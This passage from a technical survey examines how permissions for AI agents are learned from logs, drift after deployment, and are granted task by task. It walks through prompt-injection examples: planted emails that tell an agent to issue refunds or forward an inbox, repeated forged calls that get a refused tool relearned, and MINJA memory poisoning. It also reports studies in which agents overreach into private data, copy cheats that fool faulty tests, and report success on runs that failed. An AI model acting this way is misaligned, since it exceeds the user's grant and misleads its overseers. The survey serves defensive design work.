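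|---|---|---|---|
| Common overreach | 3% | 60 | Almost 100% |
| Less common overreach | 0.5% | 10 | 93% |
| Rare but necessary call | 0.1% | 2 | 2% |

Raising the threshold far enough to remove the common overreach would also remove every necessary permission that fewer than about 3% of runs use. A longer log doesn't change the order of the three expected counts, because they all grow in proportion to its length. A long enough log would bring the necessary call above the threshold, but both kinds of overreach would already be above it.

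### Removing overreach before enforcement

A company could have people review a learned policy's permissions before enforcing it, or use a filter to remove calls that the user's request does not justify.

Web security offers some evidence that cleaning a log before learning from it helps. *WAPP* (2026) presents a firewall that learns from live traffic what users may enter in each field of a website. For one username field, unfiltered learning became less safe when 0.2% of the traffic was malicious and failed by the paper's criterion at 0.5%. In a separate test, filtering the traffic before learning raised a score for resistance to such contamination from 53% to 90%.

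The same filter would probably work less well on overreach. It uses signals such as attack warnings, how often a value appears, how many sources send it and how widely it spreads over time. Common overreach comes from many trusted agents throughout the window and triggers no attack warning. Finding it requires comparing the call with the task.

SelfAudit, a method from *OverAct*, has the model justify each planned call from the user's words, then removes the calls that lack support. On moderately specific and vague requests, this reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%. The share of necessary tools that the agent called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Justification without removal increased unnecessary access by 9%.

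SelfAudit filters live calls, but a company could apply the same test to a log. It should judge each permission by the share of its calls that fail the test. If one call that passed were enough to permit a tool, a tool that agents often use unnecessarily would nearly always be permitted.

Evidence on human review is less encouraging. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The study compared three arrangements:

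| Arrangement | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|
| The person approves or denies every action | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% |
| The person sets four standing rules in advance | 39.6% |

The standing rules did badly mainly because people postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach the agent asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the standing rules.

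In this experiment, which covered one scripted day, the model reviewer saw the user's task and referred all seven overreach actions to the person, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. But people still approved 46% of the overreach actions.

Yan's participants were ordinary users judging live actions. Administrators reviewing a learned policy might be stricter, but they should still avoid approving calls one at a time. If a reviewer blocks each overreaching call with a probability of 59.6%, and the decisions are independent, the chance of approving at least one of five is 92%. Administrators should instead decide once per permission, using a sample of the underlying requests, so that they don't review the same overreach five times.

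That requires a log that links calls to requests. *Pincer* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a log. For example, it stores the request "Summarize my tax documents" with the two tax files the agent read. The log also includes accesses that software approved in the user's place, so the system treats these records as untrusted unless the user explicitly authorised each access.

Tool-removal trials can identify tools that a task does not need, but they can't stop an agent from overreaching with a tool that the task requires. If an agent has to search a customer's messages and uses the same tool to search a manager's mailbox, the company needs a rule that restricts the tool's arguments.

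## Measurements of how agents change after deployment

Even a log free of overreach describes only the agents that produced it, and agents change. Researchers have measured most causes of change separately, usually on coding agents and in experiments rather than over months of use. They rarely counted refusals, so the effects on a learned list in this table are inferences:

| Cause | False denials | Stale grants | Wrong group |
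|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation between runs | Likely after a short log | Unlikely | Possible after a short log |
| Model update | Likely if rules name exact commands | Likely if the new model prefers other tools | Possible if only some agents get the update |
| Edited prompt | When the edit adds a step | When it removes a step | When it gives the agent another job |
| New or altered tool | When the new tool is unlisted | When it replaces an old one | Unlikely |
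| Stored memory | Mainly after a tool changes | Hard to see, because agents repeat old calls | Possible, as agents' histories differ |
| New tasks | Likely | When old tasks end | Likely |
| Contact with other agents | Unlikely | Unlikely, but may add excess grants at relearning | Possible, as agents that copy each other look alike |

Many reports of drift concern only the text a model writes. A support agent that words its emails differently still needs only `send_reply`. Drift directly affects permissions only when an agent calls different tools or passes different arguments. AgentGuardian is an exception because it limits output length.

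The figures in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, come from 847 simulated workflows, so the paper gives no observed rates of drift. The twelve measures it proposes are more useful. Three of them compare which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what arguments, and a company could calculate these three from its own logs.

### Variation between runs of an unchanged agent

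Agents can vary even when nobody changes anything. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times, with the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, at zero. Gpt-4o-mini gave about five to seven different answers per prompt and llama3.1-8b gave two or three, although many users expect identical answers at this setting. These models had no tools, so the result covers only text, not tool calls.

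In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) used their own software to record the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and the hosts it contacts. The software also records the activity of any scripts the agent starts, which the agent's own trace leaves out. The researchers ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models.

To compare two runs, they work out each resource's share of the activity of its type, such as the share of network connections that went to one host. They then calculate:

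Similarity = sum of the smaller shares / sum of the larger shares

For example, if one run sends 80% of its connections to host A and 20% to host B, and another splits its connections equally between the two, the similarity is (0.5 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.54. Identical shares give 1, and runs with nothing in common give 0. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the similarity between repeated runs of the same task averaged 0.60 across the three types of resource.

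For a single type, a similarity of s corresponds to a total variation distance of (1 − s)/(1 + s), so 0.60 corresponds to 0.25. Two runs of an unchanged agent can therefore differ in about a quarter of their activity, so comparing one run before an update with one run after it gives very little evidence of whether the update changed the agent.

One task was to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. All three runs with the model GLM-5.3-Flash passed every test, and the first two were fairly similar. The third also ran `curl` 32 times, started a script for searching Google Scholar, and contacted Bing, DuckDuckGo and the computer science bibliography DBLP. A policy learned from the first two runs would have blocked all of this.

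Some of those refusals might have been correct, since Bühler and colleagues classify the DuckDuckGo search as unrequested network access. They inspected 88 task-model combinations in which all three runs passed, and in 16 of these, at least one run did something unrelated to the task.

### Model updates

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, provide the best measurement of how a new model changes tool use. They collected 143,209 runs of coding agents and sorted the tool calls by purpose, such as reading a file or running a test. One comparison gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same 110 tasks and the same surrounding software:

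| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Share of actions that read files | 32.3% | 28.4% | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| Share of actions that change files | 12.7% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| Reads that use `sed -n` | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Edits that use a Python script | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.7% |

The command `sed -n` prints selected lines of a file. Its share of file reads rose more than eightfold between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while the share of actions that read files changed by only four percentage points. A list that permits reading, editing and testing would probably have suited all four models.

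Rules on exact commands are more likely to fail, but the largest change in the table, in the use of `sed -n`, need not cause any refusals. Opus 4.6 already used that command often enough for a learned list to include it. Python edits are a bigger problem because they made up only 0.3% of Opus 4.6's edits, or roughly ten in 550 runs. A log a tenth as long would probably contain one or none. If the list left them out, the gateway would refuse about one in 22 of Opus 4.7's edits. Allowing them would be risky, because an agent that can run Python scripts can do almost anything its user account allows.

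To rule out chance, Badertdinov and Golubev also split repeated runs of the same agent into halves. The halves differed clearly on at least three of six measures in only 0.8% of comparisons. They also compared pairs of agents that used the same software and solved almost the same share of tasks but ran on different models. Of these pairs, 97% differed on at least three measures. A company that checks only whether an agent still completes its tasks with a new model could therefore overlook a large change in how the agent uses tools.

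The software around the model affects tool use at least as much as the model does. Opus 4.7 used a built-in tool for 5.5% of its file reads in the generic software and 90.5% in Claude Code. Reasoning effort also affects tool use. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 actions per run at low effort and 54.4 at the highest setting tested, and the share of runs in which it inspected its work after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Ben Naim's four triggers for relearning don't include a new release of the agent software or a change in effort.

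Using the same data, Badertdinov and Golubev could identify an agent's exact combination of model, software and settings from 111 possibilities 85.1% of the time, based on eight measurements of its behaviour. Differences in the agents' tasks may have helped. Even so, an algorithm that groups agents by their logs may partly sort them by model instead of by job. If the company updates Invoice 1 but not Invoice 2, the algorithm could separate them even though they do the same work.

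### Silent updates

A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. The evidence on this concerns judgements and text, not tool use.

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers while an agent learned from the verdicts which of 11 answering strategies to prefer. Liu measured how much learning on text tasks changed the agent's later preferences on visual tasks. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu calls an average above 0.5 strong. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18, but eight runs in June all scored exactly 0, even though the protocol and the dated model name were the same.

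Liu infers from one case that OpenAI silently updated the model. Both sets of runs went through the same third-party proxy. When Liu repeated the test through another provider on 27 June, the effect was strong again, averaging 1.25 over five runs. A lasting change to the model should have kept that score near 0. A fault at the proxy could explain the earlier June result at least as well, because the score would also be exactly 0 if the proxy returned no usable verdicts and the agent's preferences never changed.

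*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API. In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones about ten to one, and in October positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by about as much. Results for ChatGPT-4o barely changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, explains that the vendor can point the ChatGPT-5 name used in this test at updated versions. A company can avoid this kind of change by requesting a dated version, where the vendor offers one. If Liu's inference is right, though, the model behind a dated name can change too.

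### Repeating a test on a hosted model

Kaplan studied drift in a model's disposition, its stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, a chosen share of which was harmful, then asked them questions in chat, such as whether they would take more access than their task needed.

When three quarters of the advice in its training data was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave 1.2 percentage points fewer aligned answers about self-interest than a control model trained only on correct advice, a difference too small to detect. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points.

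These were deliberately altered models answering questions without tools, so the results don't show how often deployed agents drift. The method is still a good guide for a company that wants to test a hosted agent repeatedly:

- **Compare the old version with itself first.** In the earlier example, 15 of 500 replayed requests used different permissions after an update. If two replays of the old version already differ on 12, the update may have changed almost nothing. Kaplan cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed with themselves 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.
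- **Use the same requests for both versions.** Comparing them request by request removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others.
- **Calculate what the test could miss.** Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test will detect 80% of the time. For a permission that 10% of runs use, two independent replays of 500 requests can detect a change of about five percentage points. Detecting half that change takes four times as many requests.
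- **Test the settings that the agent will use.** A test with reasoning switched on may miss changes that appear when an operator turns it off to save money.

### Edited prompts

Operators also change agents by editing their instructions. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 edited agent skills and found that the edits changed a rule or procedure in 55% of them. Successive versions were typically less than three days apart, so a 30-day observation window could easily cover several versions of the instructions.

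Edits raised the number of shell commands in 12% of the skills and lowered it in 4%, although the counting software missed most commands. If other prompts change in the same way, editing them will cause false denials more often than stale grants.

Wang and colleagues then gave four agents 80 sandbox tasks that each needed a newly added rule. Depending on the model, agents with the old instructions took the required action in 42–62% of runs, and agents with the new ones in 58–81%. A log from before the edit would therefore often already contain the action. If it didn't, the gateway would start refusing the action after the edit. When the agents could decide whether to open the skill, about half of the increase remained, so the refusals might appear in only some runs.

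Removing a rule has a less complete effect. In single answers without tools, removal lowered compliance by 27–33 percentage points across eight models. When maintainers had replaced the rule with another, compliance with the old rule fell by 58 points, but this figure comes from only 24 cases. A replacement can cause both errors at once, because the list blocks the new step and still permits the old one.

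### New and altered tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) monitored public MCP servers for 16 months and counted 177,436 agent tools, the figure that Surapani and colleagues cite. A list of permitted tools will block any tool created after the list was learned.

Action tools, which modify something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use, estimated from downloads. Download counts were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. The share of new servers built with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, so the number of servers may keep growing faster than people can review them.

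General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads. An agent with a browser can take on entirely new work without being refused access, so a gateway log with no refusals is weak evidence that the agent's permissions still match its work.

Stein did not track changes to individual servers. Such changes can undermine a rule without causing either a refusal or a stale grant. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar service that renames the field `attendees` to `guests`. If a company's rule permits only colleagues in `attendees`, a gateway that checks only that field would let the agent invite anyone after the change. The meaning of a number can also change. Priority 1 is already the highest priority in some interfaces to Todoist, a task manager, and the lowest in others.

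Agents don't always adapt quickly to new versions of their tools. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents on six versions of a collection of tools, and the highest success rate was only about 42% of tasks. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), the reliable group of tools changes partway through the test. Agents' behavior after the change depended on which group they had used before, and one agent kept calling the old group. The first refused tool calls may therefore come well after the tools change.

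*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measures how agents running on 20 models adjust to a change in their environment. Agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool calls per task before the change, 12.70 on the first task it affected, and 11.21 by the fourth. If a company relearned permissions immediately after a change, its log would include the extra calls, some of which the agents may soon stop making.

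### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes or conversation histories and reuse what worked before. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, six models completed a task and then did a similar one, either on the same version of the service or after a silent change. Other agents did the second task with no experience. The service accepted outdated calls without an error:

| Success on the second task | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
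|---|---|---|---|
| Complete documentation | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs, whereas agents without experience searched it in every run where only the documentation named the fields. Some agents still wrote `attendees` even when the current tool definition listed `guests`.

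This matters for learned permissions because logs from experienced agents will contain few documentation searches. A policy learned from those logs, particularly one that requires a minimum number of uses before granting a tool, might remove the search tool just before a change makes it necessary. It might also remove tools that read back stored results. Agents that repeated an outdated call and then read back the result corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs, so denying those tools would prevent that correction.

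Memory can also hide stale grants, because a permission appears to be in use if an agent keeps calling an old tool that still accepts requests. Users may not notice either, since agents with complete documentation reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. The services in these experiments were small and artificial, and real ones often return errors that would prompt an agent to check.

Two agents with the same model and prompt can also come to behave differently because their memories differ, as the medical agent in *EATS* suggests. A grouping algorithm could then treat them as having different jobs.

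### New tasks

The agent's work can change while its model, prompt and tools stay the same. Bühler and colleagues' results give a rough measure of the effect. When they replaced one or two of a task's three runs with runs of a very different task, the average similarity between runs fell from 0.60 to 0.30. Two of the three pairs of runs in each mixed set come from different tasks, so the similarity between tasks must be about 0.15, a quarter of the similarity between runs of the same task. They chose the most dissimilar tasks, so an ordinary shift in users' requests would have a smaller effect. Still, Sequeira and Iqbal's transfer between benchmarks suggests that new tasks can cause many false denials.

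New tasks are also the most direct cause of a wrong group assignment. Suppose Support 1 starts answering suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices in June. The gateway refuses its calls to `lookup_supplier`. If the company adds that tool to the support group, Support 2 gets it too. If it moves Support 1 to the invoice group, the agent loses `send_reply` and gains permission to post to the ledger. Neither group fits, and the company had no advance warning from a version change.

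### Contact with other agents

Agents that see each other's work can copy each other's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which only code written to fool it could pass. The instructions forbade such code but allowed agents to report the faulty test.

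In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of agents that saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The agents' models and instructions stayed fixed, so a company that monitored only for updates would have missed this increase.

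Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The effect was also limited when a fresh agent took over with only another agent's written notes. Of these agents, 39% cheated on a new problem, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

Vaid measured the code that agents submitted, not the tools they called. A list of permitted tools would not have stopped the cheating, because the agents' job was to write and submit code. If unnecessary tool calls spread in the same way, they could pass a frequency threshold, and the relearned groups could then include permissions that agents don't need. Agents that copied each other would also look more alike in the log than their jobs warrant, so an algorithm could merge groups that should stay separate.

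### The missing test across time

A limited search of research preprints found no study that learns an agent's permissions in one period and tests them unchanged in a later one. The closest evidence comes from D'Antoni and colleagues, who tested policies for cloud accounts on later parts of the same logs.

Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege in agents. They want studies to report false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. A test over time should also count unused permissions, to find stale grants.

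Such a test could separate the causes of change. Researchers would first replay the same requests under a frozen policy, changing nothing, to measure chance variation. They could then change only the model, only the prompt or only the tools, and finally switch to requests from a later month. Every step but the last needs only a sandbox, and existing data may cover some of them. Badertdinov and Golubev have released a selection of their runs. If it includes two successive models on the same tasks, an engineer could learn a list of allowed commands from the older model's runs and count how many of the newer model's calls fall outside it. The last step needs real requests from a deployed agent, recorded months apart.

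## Systems that update permissions or grant them task by task

Agents change, and operators don't know how long learned permissions will stay valid. Operators can keep standing groups and revise the lists when something changes, which requires a reliable way to notice changes in time. Alternatively, they can grant permissions for one task and withdraw them when it ends, but then they must reliably work out what each task requires.

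### Detecting when an agent has changed

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a live register of a bank's agents that stops any agent without a current validation from running. The register watches for change in three ways:

- It compares a fingerprint of the agent's prompt with the registered version, on every run for the riskiest agents. A mismatch suspends the agent.
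- It checks which version of the model the vendor is running, every hour for the riskiest agents. A new version suspends the agent until it passes validation again.
- It measures how far the agent's written reasoning has drifted from a baseline recorded during validation.

The drift measurement could catch a silent model update, which the other two checks would miss. An embedding model converts the reasoning from each run into a list of numbers. For the riskiest agents, the system averages these lists over at least 500 validation runs. It does the same for the latest 100 live runs and calculates:

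Drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two averages

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so an agent that reasons exactly as before scores 0.

Two averages from an unchanged agent also differ by chance. To allow for this, Narayanan and Nagaraj draw one random sample of 500 and another of 100 from the validation runs, measure the drift between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. They set the alarm threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The sample sizes have to match those in live use. When they split the 500 runs into two halves instead, the threshold was so low that about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents set off the alarm.

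If drift is between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of runs while the agent keeps working. If drift is higher, or if the review stays open too long, the system quarantines the agent and every agent that relies on its output. At a 5% threshold, a company that checks 40 unchanged agents a day should still expect about two reviews a day.

In a test on 17 simulated agents, the monitor flagged all seven that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. The test was easy because it used artificial vectors in place of the agents' reasoning, and the drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. Drift in a model's reasoning, like other changes in its text, is a poor guide to permissions. A company could apply the same calibration to each tool's share of calls, but someone would still have to decide which permissions to add or remove.

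### Testing a model update before adopting it

A company can also test a new model before its agents start using it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests writing down what the model must do, sorting test requests by type of risk, and rejecting an update if the model scores below the required level for any type. An invoice agent might have separate tests for everyday entries, payments and quarter-end work. A model that handles 99% of invoices but can't close the books would fail, even with a high average score.

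Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, while output that required strict formatting changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. The trial didn't test permissions, and the researchers acknowledge setting the pass marks by intuition.

They ran each prompt only three to five times, which is too few for a release decision. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a company needs 59 consecutive passes. It also needs the vendor to keep the old version available while it runs the tests.

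### How automatic relearning lets access grow

If a new model fails because it needs another tool, the company could relearn the list from recent logs, including refused calls. Attackers can exploit this if it happens automatically. Silverlock warns in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action "until it looks routine". Suppose relearning also applies Ben Naim's threshold of more than five uses to refused calls. An attacker could then email six forged invoices, each containing an instruction to call `issue_refund`. If the agent obeys, the gateway refuses all six calls, but the next update permits the agent to use `issue_refund`.

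The attacker may not have to repeat the instruction. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to plant malicious records in an agent's memory. It planted the records in 98.2% of attempts and had an average attack success rate of 76.8%. An agent with such records in its memory could make the repeated calls itself.

Access can also grow without an attacker, because relearning keeps any overreach that has become common. Drift alarms may miss this growth if it is slow. Suppose a company relearns every month and investigates only if the distribution of calls has moved by more than 0.05 since the previous month. A shift of 0.04 a month never sets off the alarm but can add up to 0.48 over a year. If the company also compared each month with the last version a person approved, it would notice a steady shift in the second month.

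### A fixed upper limit

Zhang and Zhang propose a limit that no amount of relearning can raise. When a user authorises an agent, the grant sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it. The permissions in force at any time are:

Active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means a permission has to be in both sets. The system may remove active permissions at any time. It may add permissions below the ceiling if the agent meets a condition set in advance, such as 200 runs without an error. Only a new authorisation from the user can raise the ceiling.

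An attacker who controls the agent might be able to produce those 200 clean runs, so the company should assume that an attacker can get every permission up to the ceiling. The condition still reduces the agent's access in normal use. It keeps an attacker below the ceiling only if it includes something the agent can't produce, such as an outside evaluation or a person's signature.

The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid. Any other change suspends it, even if every call would stay below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang count a move to a new stage of a task as a change, which none of Ben Naim's four relearning triggers covers. For example, when a coding agent moves from testing its work to publishing it, a mistake has more serious consequences, even though the model, prompt and tools are the same.

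They prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling as long as every call passes through the check, no call does more than the check accounts for, sub-agents get no extra authority, and the agent can't alter the checking software. Tools can break the second condition. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file-writing tool whose description doesn't mention that it also sends its own name and the file's size to a metrics service.

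Zhang and Zhang report no measurements and do not say how to choose the ceiling. A lower ceiling gives more protection but interrupts useful work and sends more requests to a person.

### MiniScope: the least access for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, assign permissions when a user makes a request. Their system grants access through the scopes that services such as Gmail already define. It works in four steps:

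1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use.
2. A solver finds the least permissive scopes that cover the plan.
3. If the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope asks for them. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes and adds the user's credentials only if the call passes. The agent never sees the credentials.

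The solver uses a hierarchy in which a scope ranks above another if it allows everything the other does and more. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best result, because several branches of the hierarchy may cover the same operation. This is true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. It chooses scopes that cover every operation and minimises:

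Total cost = sum of the operations that each chosen scope allows

This formula can count an operation twice. Suppose a plan needs operations A and D. One scope allows A, B and C, another allows B, C and D, and a third allows A, B, C, D and E. The two small scopes score 3 + 3 = 6 and the large one scores 5, so the solver chooses the large one because its score is lower, even though the small scopes together allow only four different operations. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the formula, so a company could count each operation once or give payments a higher score.

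A more serious limitation is that the agent writes the plan, and an attacker may have influenced it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to Gmail, which the user can refuse. If the user had chosen "always allow" for full access on an earlier task, MiniScope would allow the deletion.

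### Progent: approval for every expansion

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. A language model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. One rule might let the agent read only the 20 most recent emails. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent refuses any call that no rule covers.

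The model may revise the policy after each tool call. It first decides, without seeing the result, whether the call could justify a change, so planted text in the result can't affect that decision. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy.

Progent then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the change only narrows access, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change expands access and needs approval.

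In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task in it is to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. This expansion needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name, and Progent applies the change at once. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows this instruction and proposes adding `send_email`, the solver reports another expansion. Both expansions came from text in an email, and the solver can't determine which is legitimate, so the approver has to decide.

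*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that planted text could lead Progent's model to relax the policy. The solver check addresses this risk only if someone reviews the policy expansions.

### What the tests found

| | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | Two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB |
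| Attack success | Not measured | From 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB |
| Task success | Not measured | About the same as without Progent |
| Prompts to users | For 18–60% of requests, in a simulation | For 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo |
| Added delay | 1–6%, excluding the user's reply | Not reported |

Shi and colleagues measured these attack figures while automatically approving every expansion in Progent, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the whole improvement came from the policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut attack success to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero with a human reviewer, but the test assumed a reviewer who never grants unrestricted payments and always rejects a malicious address. Real users may do worse, since people in Yan's experiment approved 46% of the overreach that a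 model had referred to them.

The 6% figure also depends on the agents having access to harmless read-only tools from the start. If each of the earlier fleet's 2,000 daily calls led to an update, 6% would mean 120 approvals a day. The real number should be lower, since many calls need no update.

Progent blocked far more legitimate work in Sequeira and Iqbal's test than in Shi and colleagues' test. Sequeira and Iqbal used policies that listed exact values from past runs, while Shi and colleagues generated a policy for each request. The benchmarks also differed, but the results suggest that how a company writes its rules matters more than the software that enforces them.

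MiniScope added about 0.3 seconds to tasks that involved several applications, which took 5.23 seconds with it and 4.91 seconds without it. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead of MiniScope's solver, these tasks took 20.5 seconds. The models Zhu and colleagues tried often chose more access than necessary.

The number of prompts is a bigger problem. If 18–60% of requests trigger a prompt, a fleet with 400 runs a day would generate 72 to 240 prompts daily. The low end depends on users often choosing "always allow", which turns a task grant back into a standing permission. Real products prompt users less often but request more access at the start. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete emails, although its advertised functions were read-only.

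Consent can cover a limited area instead. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), an agent answering a product inquiry asks to search the sales folder. The user's approval covers that folder, so the agent's next step there needs no prompt. The system asks the user again when the agent tries to open a file of passwords. When the agent tries to email a private key to a competitor, a fixed rule blocks the email without prompting the user.

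### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock has people define tasks in advance, so nobody has to approve access during a run. Each task template lists the permissions for one kind of task. When a task starts, the system keeps only the listed permissions that the user also holds and the data owners allow. The agent gets a credential that expires when the task ends.

Permissions can only shrink during the run, and a control called the Trust Ratchet removes some of them when the agent reads protected data. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent collects a payment report every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to open support cases with the payment company. Before the agent sees the report, the system removes its access to the payment company and to support cases. A note planted in a ledger contains an instruction to attach the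 full account history to a support case, but the system blocks the call. A standing list of permissions would have allowed it, because opening support cases is part of the agent's job.

The same restriction blocks legitimate work. If the agent finds an error in the report, it can't open a support case in that run, so somebody has to authorise a new task. The ratchet also can't stop a leak through a destination that is still open, so the example limits the summary to a fixed set of numbers with no free text.

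After each run, a review process looks for unused permissions and for refusals that coincide with failed work. It proposes changes to the template, which a person approves for future runs only. Silverlock has a person review removals too, because an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

The model is a reference design without measurements, and Silverlock leaves one problem open. If an agent works for both Alice and Bob, and only Alice may see the revenue figures, the agent could reveal them when answering Bob. A security group doesn't solve this either, because its list specifies what the agent may do regardless of who is asking.

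### The case for each approach

An administrator can read a standing list of permissions before any agent runs, and an auditor can later check exactly what it allowed. The gateway applies the list without interpreting the user's request, so neither an ambiguous request nor planted text can change it. Enforcing the list requires no extra model calls or prompts during a run. These advantages are greatest for agents that do the same work every day.

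The list's weakness is that it covers all of an agent's jobs at once. Adam and colleagues observed Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a settings file containing a secret key into a new project and then publish the project, as the user had asked. A list that permits both actions can't prevent this. Cutting off network access would prevent it, but the researchers expect users to remove such a restriction quickly because it stops them from working.

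Granting permissions task by task suits varied work better than using learned groups. It also leaves fewer unused permissions for an attacker to exploit, and it doesn't assume that next month's tasks will resemble last month's. But the system has to work out correctly what each task needs. PRISM's router chose the wrong role for 5.4% of tasks. At 400 runs a day, about 22 would get the wrong role. Some requests don't contain enough information to determine the right permissions, such as when a user tells an agent to do whatever an email says.

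Drift can also affect task grants if a model writes them. Attacks on Progent succeeded less than 5% of the time with every policy-writing model that Shi and colleagues tried, but only the best model lowered the rate to 1%. A company that replaces its policy-writing model should test the new one, just as it would if it replaced the agent's model.

### One invoice agent under a combined design

A company can use a standing list of permissions as the upper limit and grant each task part of it. The papers above support parts of this design but don't test the whole.

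For the invoice agent from the earlier examples, the standing limit contains the group's four tools from the April log and `close_quarter`, which the finance team added by hand. Entries and payments may not exceed $5,000 and must go to approved suppliers. The company then defines three tasks:

| Task | What starts it | Permissions during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice | A new message in the invoice mailbox | Read that message, look up suppliers, post one entry |
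| Pay invoices | The weekly payment schedule | Schedule payments for entries that a person has approved |
| Close the books | The finance calendar | Call `close_quarter` |

An event starts each task, so no model has to interpret a request. When the $1,240 invoice from Harlow Paper arrives, the agent may read only that message. Once it has identified Harlow Paper as supplier 88, the gateway automatically restricts `post_entry` to that supplier.

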